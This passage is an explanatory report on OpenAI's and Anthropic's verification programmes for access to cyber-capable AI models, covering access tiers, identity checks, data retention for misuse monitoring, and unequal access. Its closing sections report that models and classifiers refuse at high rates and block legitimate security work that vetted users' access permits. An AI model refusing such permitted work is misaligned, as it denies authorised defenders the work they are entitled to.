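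OpenAI first gave full access to Astra's cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which according to Fortune (2026) includes the US government and companies in its trusted access programme. Access through Daybreak Blue was to follow. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue.

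OpenAI's guide to the programme, written when GPT-5.5 was the current model, explains how the company checks a user's purpose. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, the defensive work they plan, and the workspace they will use, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers.

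Anthropic uses the names Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. Until October 2026, the company's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, which covered its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three levels that replaced it on 6 October, which also include Mythos:

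| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming security flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

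Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security firm must also supply evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This addresses consent, which the text of a request does not establish, although Anthropic relies on the company's word for individual tests.

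Anthropic forbids some uses at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. A verified user who asks for ransomware to use against a victim should therefore still get a refusal.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with different safeguards. It has added Mythos 5.2 to the programme. From 15 December 2026, it requires Defense Access users to have a login method that resists phishing and no longer lets them use long-lived access keys. These rules make it harder for a criminal to take over an account that has already passed the checks.

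### Privacy, unequal access and blocked security work

Verification requires users to give the provider sensitive information. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, by the research firm Forrester, reports that another company, Persona, carries out Anthropic's identity checks, while Anthropic, as the data controller, decides how the data is used. By default, Anthropic also stores exchanges with Mythos models for 30 days to monitor them for misuse. A security team's exchanges could reveal unfixed flaws in its own systems. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns that information held for safety monitoring could now become visible to government.

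Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's response, a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The automated monitoring would run on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so Anthropic would not have to keep a copy. Until the system is available, eligible customers can keep any existing agreement that Anthropic will not retain their data. This answers much of the objection for large organisations, but an individual researcher is unlikely to have such an agreement.

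The programmes also favour established organisations. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher levels, and users on its free plan can't apply at all. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune which organisations were testing Astra's full capabilities, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose them fairly. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Both companies therefore have a commercial interest in deciding who gets an advantage in security.

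OpenAI and Anthropic present the limits as temporary and point to other ways of helping defenders. OpenAI plans to widen access once it has seen how Astra performs with the first testers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and the release of Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. Organisations can therefore benefit from the model without direct access to it, but only for the tasks Anthropic has built into the product.

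For many security workers, the immediate problem is that the safeguards block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across the leading models. The blogger Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks make on their customers. Banks verify a customer's identity, learn that customer's normal activity, and look more closely at unusual cases. This approach is difficult to apply to security work because writing attack code may be routine for a security tester but looks highly unusual compared with what most users do.

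OpenAI responded to the complaints with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders. But it expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users more at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. Approval reduces these interruptions but does not end them. Anthropic tells verified users that its models and classifiers may still block work that their access level permits.
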